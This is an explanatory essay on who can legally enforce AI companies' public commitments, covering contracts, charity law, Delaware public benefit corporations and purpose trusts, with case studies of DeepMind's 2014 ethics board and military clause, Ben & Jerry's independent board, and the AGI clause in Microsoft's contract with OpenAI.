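# Who can enforce an AI lab's commitments, and whether the commitments held

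## What makes a company's promise enforceable

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies make public commitments about how they will build and sell their systems. These cover matters such as safety tests before a release, who controls the company, what it exists to do, and which customers it will refuse. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable systems (known in the field as "labs"), have each made several. Most such commitments are unilateral pledges, which the company can publish and change without anyone else's agreement. A few have an outside enforcer, meaning a person or body outside the company's management with a legal right to insist that the company keep the commitment.

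That right matters most once the promise becomes expensive to keep. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call public companies' tendency to shed their social commitments over time "amoral drift." Boards fear that a bidder with fewer scruples can offer shareholders a higher price, and many directors believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that they have a duty to maximize shareholder value. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, extends the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that the heavier pressure on a private AI company comes from employees and suppliers with large stakes in its future profits.

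Under American contract law, a company's promise is generally enforceable only if the other side gave something in exchange, or if a particular person reasonably relied on it and lost by doing so. Otherwise, the company has to build the promise into a legal structure that carries its own duties. Suppose a lab announces on its website that it will never sell its models to an army, then accepts a large army contract two years later. People who read the pledge, including any who chose the lab's products because of it, ordinarily couldn't get a court to enforce it.

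Four legal forms can give a promise like Larch's some force: a contract, a charity, a Delaware public benefit corporation and a Delaware purpose trust. (Delaware is the state where many large American companies incorporate, so its law governs their internal affairs wherever they have their offices.)

### Standing, remedy and amendment

Anyone who wants to sue must first have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Maintaining Standing* uses the definition in *Black's Law Dictionary*, which requires the plaintiff to have a sufficient stake in the dispute and a "legally protectable and tangible interest" in it. A reader of Larch's website who is disappointed by the army contract does not have that kind of interest.

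Enforceability also depends on the remedy, meaning what a court can order if the plaintiff wins. Damages are money that compensates for the plaintiff's own loss. An injunction is an order to do something or stop doing it. The difference matters for Larch's promise because a plaintiff who objects to the sale on principle has probably lost no money by it. Damages would then come to little or nothing, and only an injunction would stop the sale.

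Both of these can become irrelevant if the company can change its promise. If Larch's managers can rewrite the promise the week before they sign a contract with the army, there is no breach to sue over.

Two matters of fact decide whether anyone uses a right that exists on paper. The holder has to want the promise kept, and has to find out when the company breaks it. Put together, these points give five questions for any commitment:

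1. Who holds the right to enforce it?
2. Does that party want the promise kept?
3. Can that party see a breach?
4. What remedy does that party have?
5. Who can change the terms?

Motive is the easiest of these to overlook, because a right looks the same in the legal documents whether its holder would profit or suffer from a breach.

### Contract

Larch could put its promise into a contract. Suppose it rents computing power from a cloud company whose staff dislike military work, and the cloud company insists on a clause that bars Larch from selling to armies. The cloud company is then Larch's counterparty, meaning the other party to the contract. It can sue if Larch breaks the clause, and it can also agree to change the clause.

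Normally only the parties to a contract can sue to enforce it. American courts make an exception for outsiders if the parties meant to give them an enforceable right, but merely benefiting from the contract isn't enough. Commercial contracts often include a sentence that rules out claims by outsiders. People who live near the army's targets would benefit from Larch's clause but couldn't enforce it.

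The clause then works only as long as the cloud company wants to enforce it, and that may change. The cloud company might change its mind about military work and start bidding for it. It might also buy shares in Larch, after which every army contract would raise the value of its own investment. The drafting also affects whether the cloud company can detect a breach. A contract can give it a right to inspect Larch's books or receive regular reports. Without such a right, it learns about the sale only when the press reports it.

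Contract offers the most flexible remedies of the four forms, since the parties can write their own. They can fix a sum that Larch must pay for each breach, or agree that the cloud company may cut off Larch's computing power, which would probably deter Larch more than any lawsuit. They can also send disputes to private arbitration, in which case the public may never learn of them.

The clause's weak point is that the two parties can agree to delete it, perhaps in return for a higher rent, without consulting or even informing the people it protected. The cloud company can also leave the clause in place and decline to sue.

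### Charity law

A charity must use its assets for its stated purposes. One organized as a nonprofit corporation has directors but no shareholders, and the directors owe their duties to those purposes. Because a purpose can't sue, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, enforces the duties on the public's behalf. Typically only the directors and the attorney general have standing to enforce them, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Some states may also let donors sue, but Delaware does not.

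California's rules are a little wider than that summary suggests. Its Corporations Code has a section, 5142, that lists who may sue to stop, correct or obtain damages for the breach of a charitable trust, a phrase that here covers the assets a nonprofit holds for its purposes. Directors are on the list. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court considered a director who had sued her fellow directors and then lost her seat. As Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Law* explains, the court held unanimously that such a director can carry on with the suit. Had it gone the other way, a board could have ended an awkward case by getting rid of the plaintiff. (California calls its charities "nonprofit public benefit corporations". They have nothing to do with Delaware's public benefit corporation, which is a business.)

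Suppose Larch is a nonprofit whose founding document states its purpose as developing AI for peaceful uses only. The army contract now looks like a misuse of charitable assets. An attorney general could ask a court to block the contract, make the directors repay the charity, or remove them. An attorney general can also demand the charity's records, and so can find a breach more easily than an ordinary member of the public can.

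Whether a promise can be enforced depends heavily on where it is written. If the ban on military sales appears only on Larch's website, and the founding document gives the purpose as developing AI "for the benefit of humanity", the attorney general has a much harder case, because Larch's directors can argue that arming a friendly democracy benefits humanity. The duty applies to the charity's purpose and doesn't automatically extend to everything its managers have announced.

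An attorney general may also lack the resources or political will to act. Nearly 114,000 charities had registered in California when the state's Court of Appeal ruled on Turner's case in 2021. The court acknowledged the "practical limitations" on the attorney general's resources and accepted that political concerns can discourage an investigation of respectable trustees, according to the Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court Review December 2022* (2022). The state's Supreme Court later reversed the decision on who may sue, but this did not affect the observation about resources. A relator suit, in which a private person sues in the state's name, partly addresses the problem but still requires the attorney general's consent.

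A charity's purposes are harder to change than the terms of a contract. A board can usually amend them for the future, but assets the charity already holds must generally still be used for the purposes under which it received them, and a large transfer out of the charity involves the attorney general or a court. In practice, these matters are often negotiated, and an attorney general who could sue may accept written commitments instead, as California's did from OpenAI in a memorandum about its restructuring.

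### The Delaware public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit, and its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The rest of the subchapter removes most of the legal duty to the public that this requirement appears to create.

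Section 365(b) is the main reason that the intended beneficiaries can't sue. Under it, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit, or because the company's conduct affects them. If Larch were a PBC with "the peaceful use of AI" as its benefit, people bombarded by Larch's customer would have no claim against Larch's directors.

Stockholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. If Larch is private and worth $50 billion, the plaintiffs need a stake of $1 billion. If it is listed at the same value, a $2 million stake is enough, which is 0.004% of the company. Ordinary Delaware corporations have no minimum holding for a derivative suit (a suit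 that a stockholder brings on the company's behalf), according to the law-school text Open Casebook. The 2019 version of section 367, in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), provided that holders of 2% "may maintain a derivative lawsuit". The current version bars smaller holders from bringing any type of action over the duty, not only derivative suits.

Stockholders who clear the threshold then face a standard that is lenient to directors. A director's balancing decision passes if the director was informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock does not by itself make a director interested. So Larch's directors could read a memo on the army contract, note that the revenue would pay for research into peaceful uses, vote yes, and very likely win in court, even if the decision raised the value of their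 own shares. A Delaware company can't excuse its directors from paying damages for bad faith or disloyalty, but under section 365(c), a failure to balance without a conflict of interest counts as neither unless the certificate provides that it does. In most companies, then, the directors would owe nothing personally.

The company has to disclose little. At least every two years it must send its stockholders a statement of its objectives, the standards the board has chosen for measuring progress, facts on how it did, and an assessment. It doesn't have to publish the statement or use a third-party standard or certification. Because the board picks the standards, Larch could report accurately on its research grants for a decade without mentioning an army.

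*Amoral Drift* records considerable scholarly doubt about the PBC form. Stakeholders have no right to sue, stockholders' right to sue is weak because courts defer to directors, and there has been very little public litigation. Some scholars add that the form is nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule (the doctrine that courts don't second-guess careful, unconflicted business decisions) already lets directors of an ordinary company consider outsiders' interests. That deference also means a PBC's directors who want to turn the army down can do so with little fear of a lawsuit from stockholders who wanted the money, but the form does much less to compel directors who don't want to.

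An owner of 2% of a private AI company is usually a fund, a large corporate investor or a founder, and most of them would gain from the sale, which weakens their motive to sue. Employees with shares could pool their holdings to reach the threshold, and this is perhaps the likeliest route to a suit brought on principle.

The board and stockholders can also change the benefit itself. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) included a section headed "Certain amendments and mergers; votes required", but section 363 now covers only mergers with nonprofit corporations. Amendments therefore fall under the general corporation law, which requires a board resolution and a majority of the voting shares unless the certificate sets a higher threshold. Larch's founders could set a higher threshold, and they could also ban military sales outright in the certificate. A ban would leave directors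 much less discretion than a benefit they only have to weigh.

### The Delaware purpose trust

In an ordinary trust, a person called the settlor (or trustor) gives property to trustees, who manage it for beneficiaries. If the trustees breach their duties, the beneficiaries can sue. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries, so someone else needs the power to enforce it.

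Section 3556 in the Delaware Code's *Decedents' Estates and Fiduciary Relations* title makes such a trust valid for any purpose, charitable or not, that is "not impossible of attainment". The trust's terms can appoint a person to enforce it, called the "enforcer". If there is none, or the last one no longer serves, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for business and trust disputes, appoints one. People with an interest in the purpose may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but a "general public interest" is not enough. The trust's terms can bar even people with a sufficient interest from asking, and can give one person exclusive standing. Under section 3303(b), in the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions* chapter, the settlor may also sue and may designate enforcers not yet born.

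Whoever sets up the trust (the settlor) largely chooses who can enforce it. Section 3556 does not require an enforcer to be independent of the settlor. By default an enforcer is a fiduciary, who must put the trust's purpose ahead of personal interests, but the trust's terms can waive that duty.

Larch's founders might create special shares that elect most of Larch's board and put them in a purpose trust for the peaceful use of AI. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of that company's board, is a purpose trust with special shares of this general kind. If the army wants to buy from Larch, the trustees can replace directors who favor the sale. But the trust binds the trustees and not Larch, so if the trustees do nothing, an enforcer can sue them for neglecting the trust's purpose but has no claim against Larch for signing the contract.

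If the enforcers are Larch's own investors, they might well sue trustees for blocking a lucrative contract but would have little reason to sue them for allowing it. *Amoral Drift* raises this worry about Anthropic's trust.

A court can order trustees to follow the trust's terms and can remove them for serious misconduct. Personal liability is a weaker threat, because Delaware lets those terms loosen almost every duty a trustee owes, though they can't excuse "wilful misconduct". Delaware law defines this as malicious conduct or conduct designed to defraud or to seek an unconscionable advantage. That excludes negligence, gross negligence and recklessness, so trustees who merely fail to pay attention may not be risking their own money.

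A court may change the purposes of such a trust only if they have become unlawful or the trust no longer serves any recognized purpose. But under section 3342, the trustors, serving fiduciaries and beneficiaries can together modify an irrevocable trust in writing, even against its material purpose. It was unclear how this procedure applied to purpose trusts, which have no beneficiaries to consent, until the Delaware General Assembly rewrote section 3556 in 2025. If enforcers are serving, each must now consent or at least not object in writing. If none is serving, the trustors and fiduciaries can proceed without that check. The law firm Morris Nichols, in its *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), presents the change as a way to save the time and expense of going to court. It also means that Larch's founders, trustees and enforcer could agree to remove "peaceful" from the trust's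 purpose. Founders can prevent this by expressly forbidding such changes in the trust's terms, because section 3342 then doesn't apply.

### Kept, renegotiated, lapsed, untested

At any time, a lab's commitment is in one of four states. It is *kept* if the company honored it when breaking it would have brought money, speed or some other advantage. For example, if an army offers Larch a billion dollars and Larch refuses because of its pledge, Larch has kept the pledge.

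A promise is *renegotiated* if the company and whoever has the right to enforce the promise agree to change its terms. For example, a cloud company might give up its clause in exchange for higher rent, or an attorney general might accept new undertakings in place of an old duty. Renegotiation is not a breach, and the new terms can be better than the old ones.

A commitment has *lapsed* if the company never carried it out or dropped it without anyone's agreement. Larch's commitment clearly lapsed when the company deleted the page from its website. A promise to have an oversight committee has also lapsed if the committee never meets, even if the promise is still officially in force.

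Everything else is *untested*. Larch's pledge remains untested until an army makes an offer, however sincere Larch's executives are. Different parts of a commitment can be in different states. For example, a company may hold the review meetings it promised but never face a decision on which the reviewers and the managers disagree.

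## Google's purchase of DeepMind and the promised ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a program that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Google bought the company in January 2014. As terms of the deal, the founders asked for an ethics board, a bar on military use of their technology and, by one account, control over AGI if DeepMind ever built it. Such terms should have been much stronger than a pledge on a website. Twelve years later, Google sells AI to the Pentagon for classified work, and nobody has published the agreement the founders signed.

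They were in a good position to ask. Hassabis chose Google over a higher offer from Meta (then Facebook), according to Fortune's introduction to a 2026 interview with him. DeepMind also had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843. Google could offer far more money and computing power than a games business, and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating to get them without losing control of the company.

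### What the founders obtained in 2014

The contract is secret, so everything known about it comes from people, most of them anonymous. Even the price is uncertain. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, written at the time of the sale, put the price at about $500 million. Later accounts give $600 million or £400 million.

The ethics board is the most widely reported condition of the deal. Popular Science reported that Google had to create one, but the magazine added that it had no idea what this meant. Three years later, The Guardian stated as fact in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that Google had agreed to an ethics and safety board to ensure that nobody abused its AI technology.

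The best evidence for the bar on military use is an exchange with Hassabis. Perrigo (2025), in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame*, a profile for TIME, writes that Hassabis insisted on a clause explicitly prohibiting military applications. In the accompanying interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, the interviewer said that Hassabis had signed a contract to this effect in 2014 and asked whether he had since compromised. Hassabis said he hadn't, and defended the change of policy. He did not deny that the contract existed, though he had every reason to if it didn't. This is fairly good evidence that the clause existed, but it doesn't show how the clause was worded or who could enforce it.

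The most far-reaching term is the least well sourced. One unnamed person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", drafted by senior London barristers, in the year before the purchase. That person said the agreement put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board, and that the board gave DeepMind "solid legal backing" to keep control of its most valuable and dangerous technology. A different source, close to both companies, said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

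Companies commonly have boards that advise on misuse, but a board that held the technology would let a handful of people in London withhold from Google the main thing it had paid for. If Hodson's source was right, much also depended on details that remain secret, such as how the agreement defined AGI and who would decide that DeepMind had built it. A right that began only when AGI arrived would be worth little if Google could dispute its arrival.

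### Whether the board met

By 2017 The Guardian could not find the board, and Google had not named its members. Hodson found in 2019 that their names were still not public.

Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes one meeting of a safety council that Google set up after the purchase. Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, hosted it at his rocket company SpaceX. Hassabis, Google's co-founder Larry Page and its chairman Eric Schmidt attended, and the council never met again. Musk thought the council was worthless, according to his chief of staff at the time. This recollection comes from Musk's side, and Musk soon helped to found OpenAI as a rival to Google. The council doesn't closely resemble the panel that Hodson's source described. There may have been two bodies, or one that changed its membership, or one that existed mainly on paper.

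DeepMind's health business had an ethics panel that is known to have met, and its history gives some idea of what a board without powers could do. In 2016 Suleyman started a division that built Streams, a program to warn hospital doctors when a patient was deteriorating. Streams needed patients' records, so he appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. Hodson reports, citing several people familiar with the episode, that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight, and that Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind's spokesperson had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, defended it as "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality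 and were free to speak openly.

In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news came that it would absorb DeepMind's health business. The partner hospitals got three days' notice of the change. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and the move looked to many people like a broken promise. DeepMind replied that no hospital contract had moved to Google yet, that none would without the hospital's consent, and that the change did not allow Google to use the data in other products. The hospitals could refuse because they were parties to the contracts, but the panel could only complain.

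### The talks on autonomy

The founders evidently did not think the 2014 terms were enough, because they later sought a different legal structure for the whole company. One idea was a structure of the kind that nonprofit groups use, according to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report partly reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). The founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

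In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. The Journal again relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. If their account and Hodson's are both accurate, the founders began with a board that included them and would control AGI, and ended up with one on which Google executives reviewed their own company's work.

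The failed talks are hard to reconcile with the "solid legal backing" of 2014. Perhaps the agreement covered only AGI, and the founders wanted protection for everything that came before it, or perhaps it was weaker than Hodson's source believed. Hassabis's own account, which he gave to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby for *The Infinity Machine*, fits either explanation. The book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*.

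Hassabis told Mallaby that in negotiating with Google he had wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's goodwill, and that this was very difficult to achieve. He had since come to doubt the idea. A governance board, he said, "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He thought a safety charter was no better, because people who fix their principles years in advance will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. So he put his energy into "leaning into Google rather than leaning out", on the theory that someone who has earned the company's trust will be part of the discussion when a safety question comes up. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an essay by Alexander Turner, a research scientist who resigned over Google's military contracts, quotes the passage at length.

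Turner points out that Hassabis concluded trust was the better method only after he had tried to spin DeepMind out under a semi-independent board and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had refused. Hassabis may have learned something true from losing that negotiation. But his change of mind matters for enforcement because, by this account, the most important person with an interest in insisting on the 2014 terms no longer believed in such terms.

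### Inside Google

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as the latest move by Alphabet, Google's parent company, to keep from falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis ran the combined unit, which gave him authority over far more of Google's AI than before.

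The merger also made it less clear what the old promises covered. A clause about DeepMind's technology is easy to apply while DeepMind is a separate laboratory with its own systems. But Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, came out of the merged unit, and lawyers could dispute how much of it was DeepMind's technology under a 2014 contract. Perrigo writes that the military clause "quietly disappeared" over multiple corporate restructures, but doesn't say which of them removed it. It may never have been formally repealed.

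Review now happens inside the company. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by the unit's chief operating officer and its vice-president for responsibility, which evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. Legg leads a separate AGI Safety Council. The public knows the names and jobs of members of these councils, which it never learned about the original board. But Google can rewrite the AI Principles, and in February 2025 it removed the section that had ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced the change. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said that month in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), adding that the benefits of any use must substantially outweigh the risks of harm.

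By then Google was selling services, including DeepMind's AI, to the American and Israeli militaries. Two decisions in 2026 show how the internal system works under pressure, though both are known mainly from press reports that Turner quotes.

In February Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after its proposal was among those selected. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg saw records that referred to an internal ethics review before the withdrawal. Turner, who is mostly critical of Google's process, accepts this as a sign that the ethics review sometimes affects the company's decisions.

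The other decision went the opposite way. In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree in the contract that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google gets no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Turner reads "should not" as non-binding, which seems right on the quoted terms. Google, which had earlier owed a promise about military use, could have held one from the government here, but it accepted a contract that gave it no right to enforce the limits.

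### Who could have enforced the 2014 terms

It's not publicly known who held the right to enforce the promise of an ethics board. If DeepMind the company held it, the right became nearly useless on the day the sale closed, because Google was then DeepMind's only shareholder. A sole shareholder can ordinarily replace an English company's directors whenever it likes, so any directors who sued Google would probably soon have been replaced.

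If the founders held the right personally, it survived the sale, but all three had become employees of the company they would have had to sue. Hassabis's stock from the deal was probably worth around £100 million, by Hodson's estimate, and a source close to DeepMind said that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payout. DeepMind also depended on Google's money, and would still have needed it if a founder had won in court. It lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff and billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services.

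For several years the founders probably wanted the promises kept. In 2018 all three signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and DeepMind signed as an organization. The talks on autonomy also suggest that they wanted this. By 2025 Hassabis was defending military work, arguing that the world had become "a much more dangerous place" and that nobody could assume democratic values would win. He may be right, but a clause that depends on its holder's opposition to military work offers no protection once he has changed his mind.

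The founders could learn more than any outsider because they knew the terms and, as senior managers, could find out about most contracts. Outsiders who discovered a sale to an army could not have known that it breached anything. Even insiders know less about classified work. Turner guesses that the Pentagon runs Gemini on servers cut off from Google, in which case nobody at Google DeepMind can observe how officers use it.

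The remedy might have been the strongest part of the arrangement, because English courts readily grant injunctions to enforce an express promise not to do something, such as a bar on military use. London barristers drafted the agreement, which suggests but doesn't prove that English law governed it. The ethics board would have been harder to enforce, since a judge can order a company to appoint a board but can't make the board scrutinize the company.

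As with any contract, the parties could change the terms privately at any time.

The ethics board therefore lapsed. At most it met without visible effect, and a board of Google's executives took over its job. The bar on military use also lapsed, unless the founders signed an amendment that remains secret, in which case it was renegotiated. The provision on control of AGI is untested, if the agreement still exists. That may soon matter, because in August 2026 Hassabis told colleagues that AGI felt "close at hand".

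### Influence from the inside

Hassabis could answer that this is the wrong test, because a lawsuit would have destroyed his relationship with Google, taken years, and perhaps won an injunction over a product that was already out of date. He could add that by staying he gained a say over everything Google builds. Google largely left DeepMind alone in its first five years, and he cites the free release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, as evidence of how the company behaves. The withdrawal from the drone contest is a better example here, because Google gave up possible military revenue after an internal review, though no clause from 2014 seems to have played a part.

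Hassabis also had leverage over Google that did not depend on a contract. In 2019 Hodson observed that many of DeepMind's researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, DeepMind's sole shareholder, and that this gave Hassabis power because Google would rather employ them indirectly than see them join Facebook or Apple.

Turner tried to use this kind of pressure in 2026, and his essay is the most detailed account of how much it can achieve. He reasoned that Google would care little about losing a hundred engineers but a lot about losing Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a co-lead of Gemini, who had signed the 2018 weapons pledge. About 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed their red lines. Dean then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon after refusing to drop its own limits on military use. According to the New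 York Times, the Google signatures on that brief made some officials more wary of relying on the company. More than 600 employees later signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified contracts, but Google signed one anyway.

Turner had also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for binding limits and a seven-person review body. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Turner concedes that readers can't verify his accounts of private conversations, and his belief that Dean never threatened to resign is an inference from the result. His argument rests mostly on the terms of the contract, which are easier to check. He asks when a seat at the table would ever produce a binding provision if senior people with stated objections to autonomous weapons could not obtain one in that negotiation. He adds that a person at the table faces the same pressure at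 critical moments as the governance board that Hassabis distrusts, but with less transparency and with equity and friendships at stake.

Hassabis could still be right, since nobody knows what Google would have signed without him, and Turner allows that his presence may have prevented something worse. But outsiders can't easily see the good an insider does, so it is a poor basis for their confidence.

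An insider's influence also lasts only as long as the insider stays in the role. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads the unit, reports to Pichai. Hassabis says the new role leaves him free to influence "the big picture", and it may. Dean, who had been Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation in which Google will invest. He told the New York Times that outside a public company he might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Turner's proposed review body would have relied on Google's chief scientist to appoint its members, and Turner had Dean in mind. Dean left within about four months of Turner sending the proposal to Hassabis.

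### Ben & Jerry's

The obvious comparison is the American ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose owner also accepted an independent board as a condition of the purchase. Unilever, the consumer-goods group, bought the company in 2000 and agreed to directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. These directors were not Unilever's employees, and Unilever couldn't easily remove them. The terms of the sale were also public, because Ben & Jerry's had been a listed company. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, a Fortune article about a paper by the law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, recounts what happened after the sale.

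For two decades any friction stayed private. In July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew the licence of the business that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because the independent board objected to sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. The board acted despite Unilever's objections. Customers organized counter-boycotts, and several American states, including Florida, Texas and New York, sold pension-fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months, cutting its market value by $20 billion or more. The dispute can't account for all of that loss, since Unilever's unpopular bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer-health business came in the same six months. It was certainly expensive, though, and Unilever's chief executive later resigned.

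In 2022 Unilever bypassed the board and gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories. The board sued in federal court in New York that July, arguing that the 2000 agreement left such decisions to the board. In August the judge refused to block the transfer because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The two sides settled in December on undisclosed terms, and the licensee kept its rights. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement by suppressing its public statements about the war in Gaza.

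The quarrel then spread beyond the courts. In 2025 Unilever removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, and Ben & Jerry's accused it of punishing him for supporting the brand's activism. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit later that year. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, whose shares began trading in December 2025. The independent directors can no longer put pressure on Unilever. As of 2026 the Israeli licence is still perpetual, which the directors had set out to prevent.

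Fried told Gioino that the directors "could do whatever they wanted", however much it hurt Unilever, and he calls the arrangement ill-considered. They could hurt Unilever, but that did not get them what they wanted. They had standing, cared about the promise, and could see the breach as it happened. But they needed a court to stop the transfer before it took effect, and the court declined. DeepMind's founders may have had a clause that a judge would have enforced more readily, but there is no sign that any of them took it to court.

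## The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, needed a rich partner for much the same reasons as DeepMind, but it licensed its technology to Microsoft instead of selling the company. From 2019, Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, a limit OpenAI presented as part of its mission to benefit humanity. The contracts are private, like DeepMind's, but the companies have published summaries of their main terms, and reporters and a trial have revealed some of the rest. The two companies rewrote the AGI clause at least twice, then dropped it in April 2026.

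### What Microsoft bought in 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider through its Azure business.

When OpenAI (2019) announced the deal, it said that building a product would have covered its costs but changed its focus. Instead it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would not license even pre-AGI work if that was contrary to its mission. OpenAI must have given up most of this option later, because by October 2025 Microsoft had exclusive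 rights to its models in general.

OpenAI used to state on its website that its nonprofit's board had the final say on whether AGI had arrived, according to CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms did not cover AGI.

The board had more than one definition of AGI to work with. In the 2019 announcement, Brockman described AGI as "a system capable of mastering a field of study to the world-expert level", and of mastering more fields than any one human. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A program that knew more law, chemistry and history than any professor but couldn't run a project unattended would arguably meet the first definition but not the second.

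It's also unclear how much Microsoft would have lost. On a narrow reading, Microsoft would have kept every model it already had and only missed out on the AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, a blog post that follows the wording from year to year, Willison (2026) describes a broader version that would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Even the narrow version would have hurt Microsoft, because customers would soon have wanted the better system.

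Willison quotes a 2023 column in which the financial writer Matt Levine imagined the clause working as intended. In his scenario, OpenAI's board builds a benign superintelligence, pays the investors the limited return they agreed to, parts ways with them, and goes back to running OpenAI for humanity's benefit. The investors protest but have no legal recourse.

### A definition in dollars

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The 2023 agreement included a new test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That sum was about $100 billion, according to documents that OpenAI had given its investors. The public learned of the test only in December 2024, when the technology news site The Information reported on those documents.

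According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which summarizes the same reporting, AGI had to meet the profit test as well as the older definition, which required it to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's public statement that its board would decide, because the board could have been required to apply the test when deciding.

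Most of the $100 billion was Microsoft's own return. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a target return of $92 billion on its investment of about $13 billion, California Insider reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. From 2025 the target would rise by 20% a year until Microsoft had received it, reaching about $191 billion after four increases (92 × 1.2⁴). It isn't known whether the AGI threshold rose with the target, which would have made the threshold harder for OpenAI to reach.

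OpenAI's investors had accepted a cap on their profits, with anything above it going to the nonprofit. Tying the definition of AGI to that cap meant that Microsoft would be paid in full before it lost the technology. It also gave Microsoft some protection against a board that declared AGI early to escape a bad bargain. But profit is a poor measure of what a system can do. If several companies built equally capable systems at about the same time, competition would push prices down, and perhaps none of them would earn $100 billion. OpenAI could then have a system that outperformed nearly every human worker but was not AGI under its contract.

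At the time of the report, OpenAI was losing money and expected its first annual profit in 2029. One of The Information's sources said Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If that was right, and "any" included AGI, the clause would not have limited Microsoft's access in the years when most of the people negotiating the clause expected AGI to matter.

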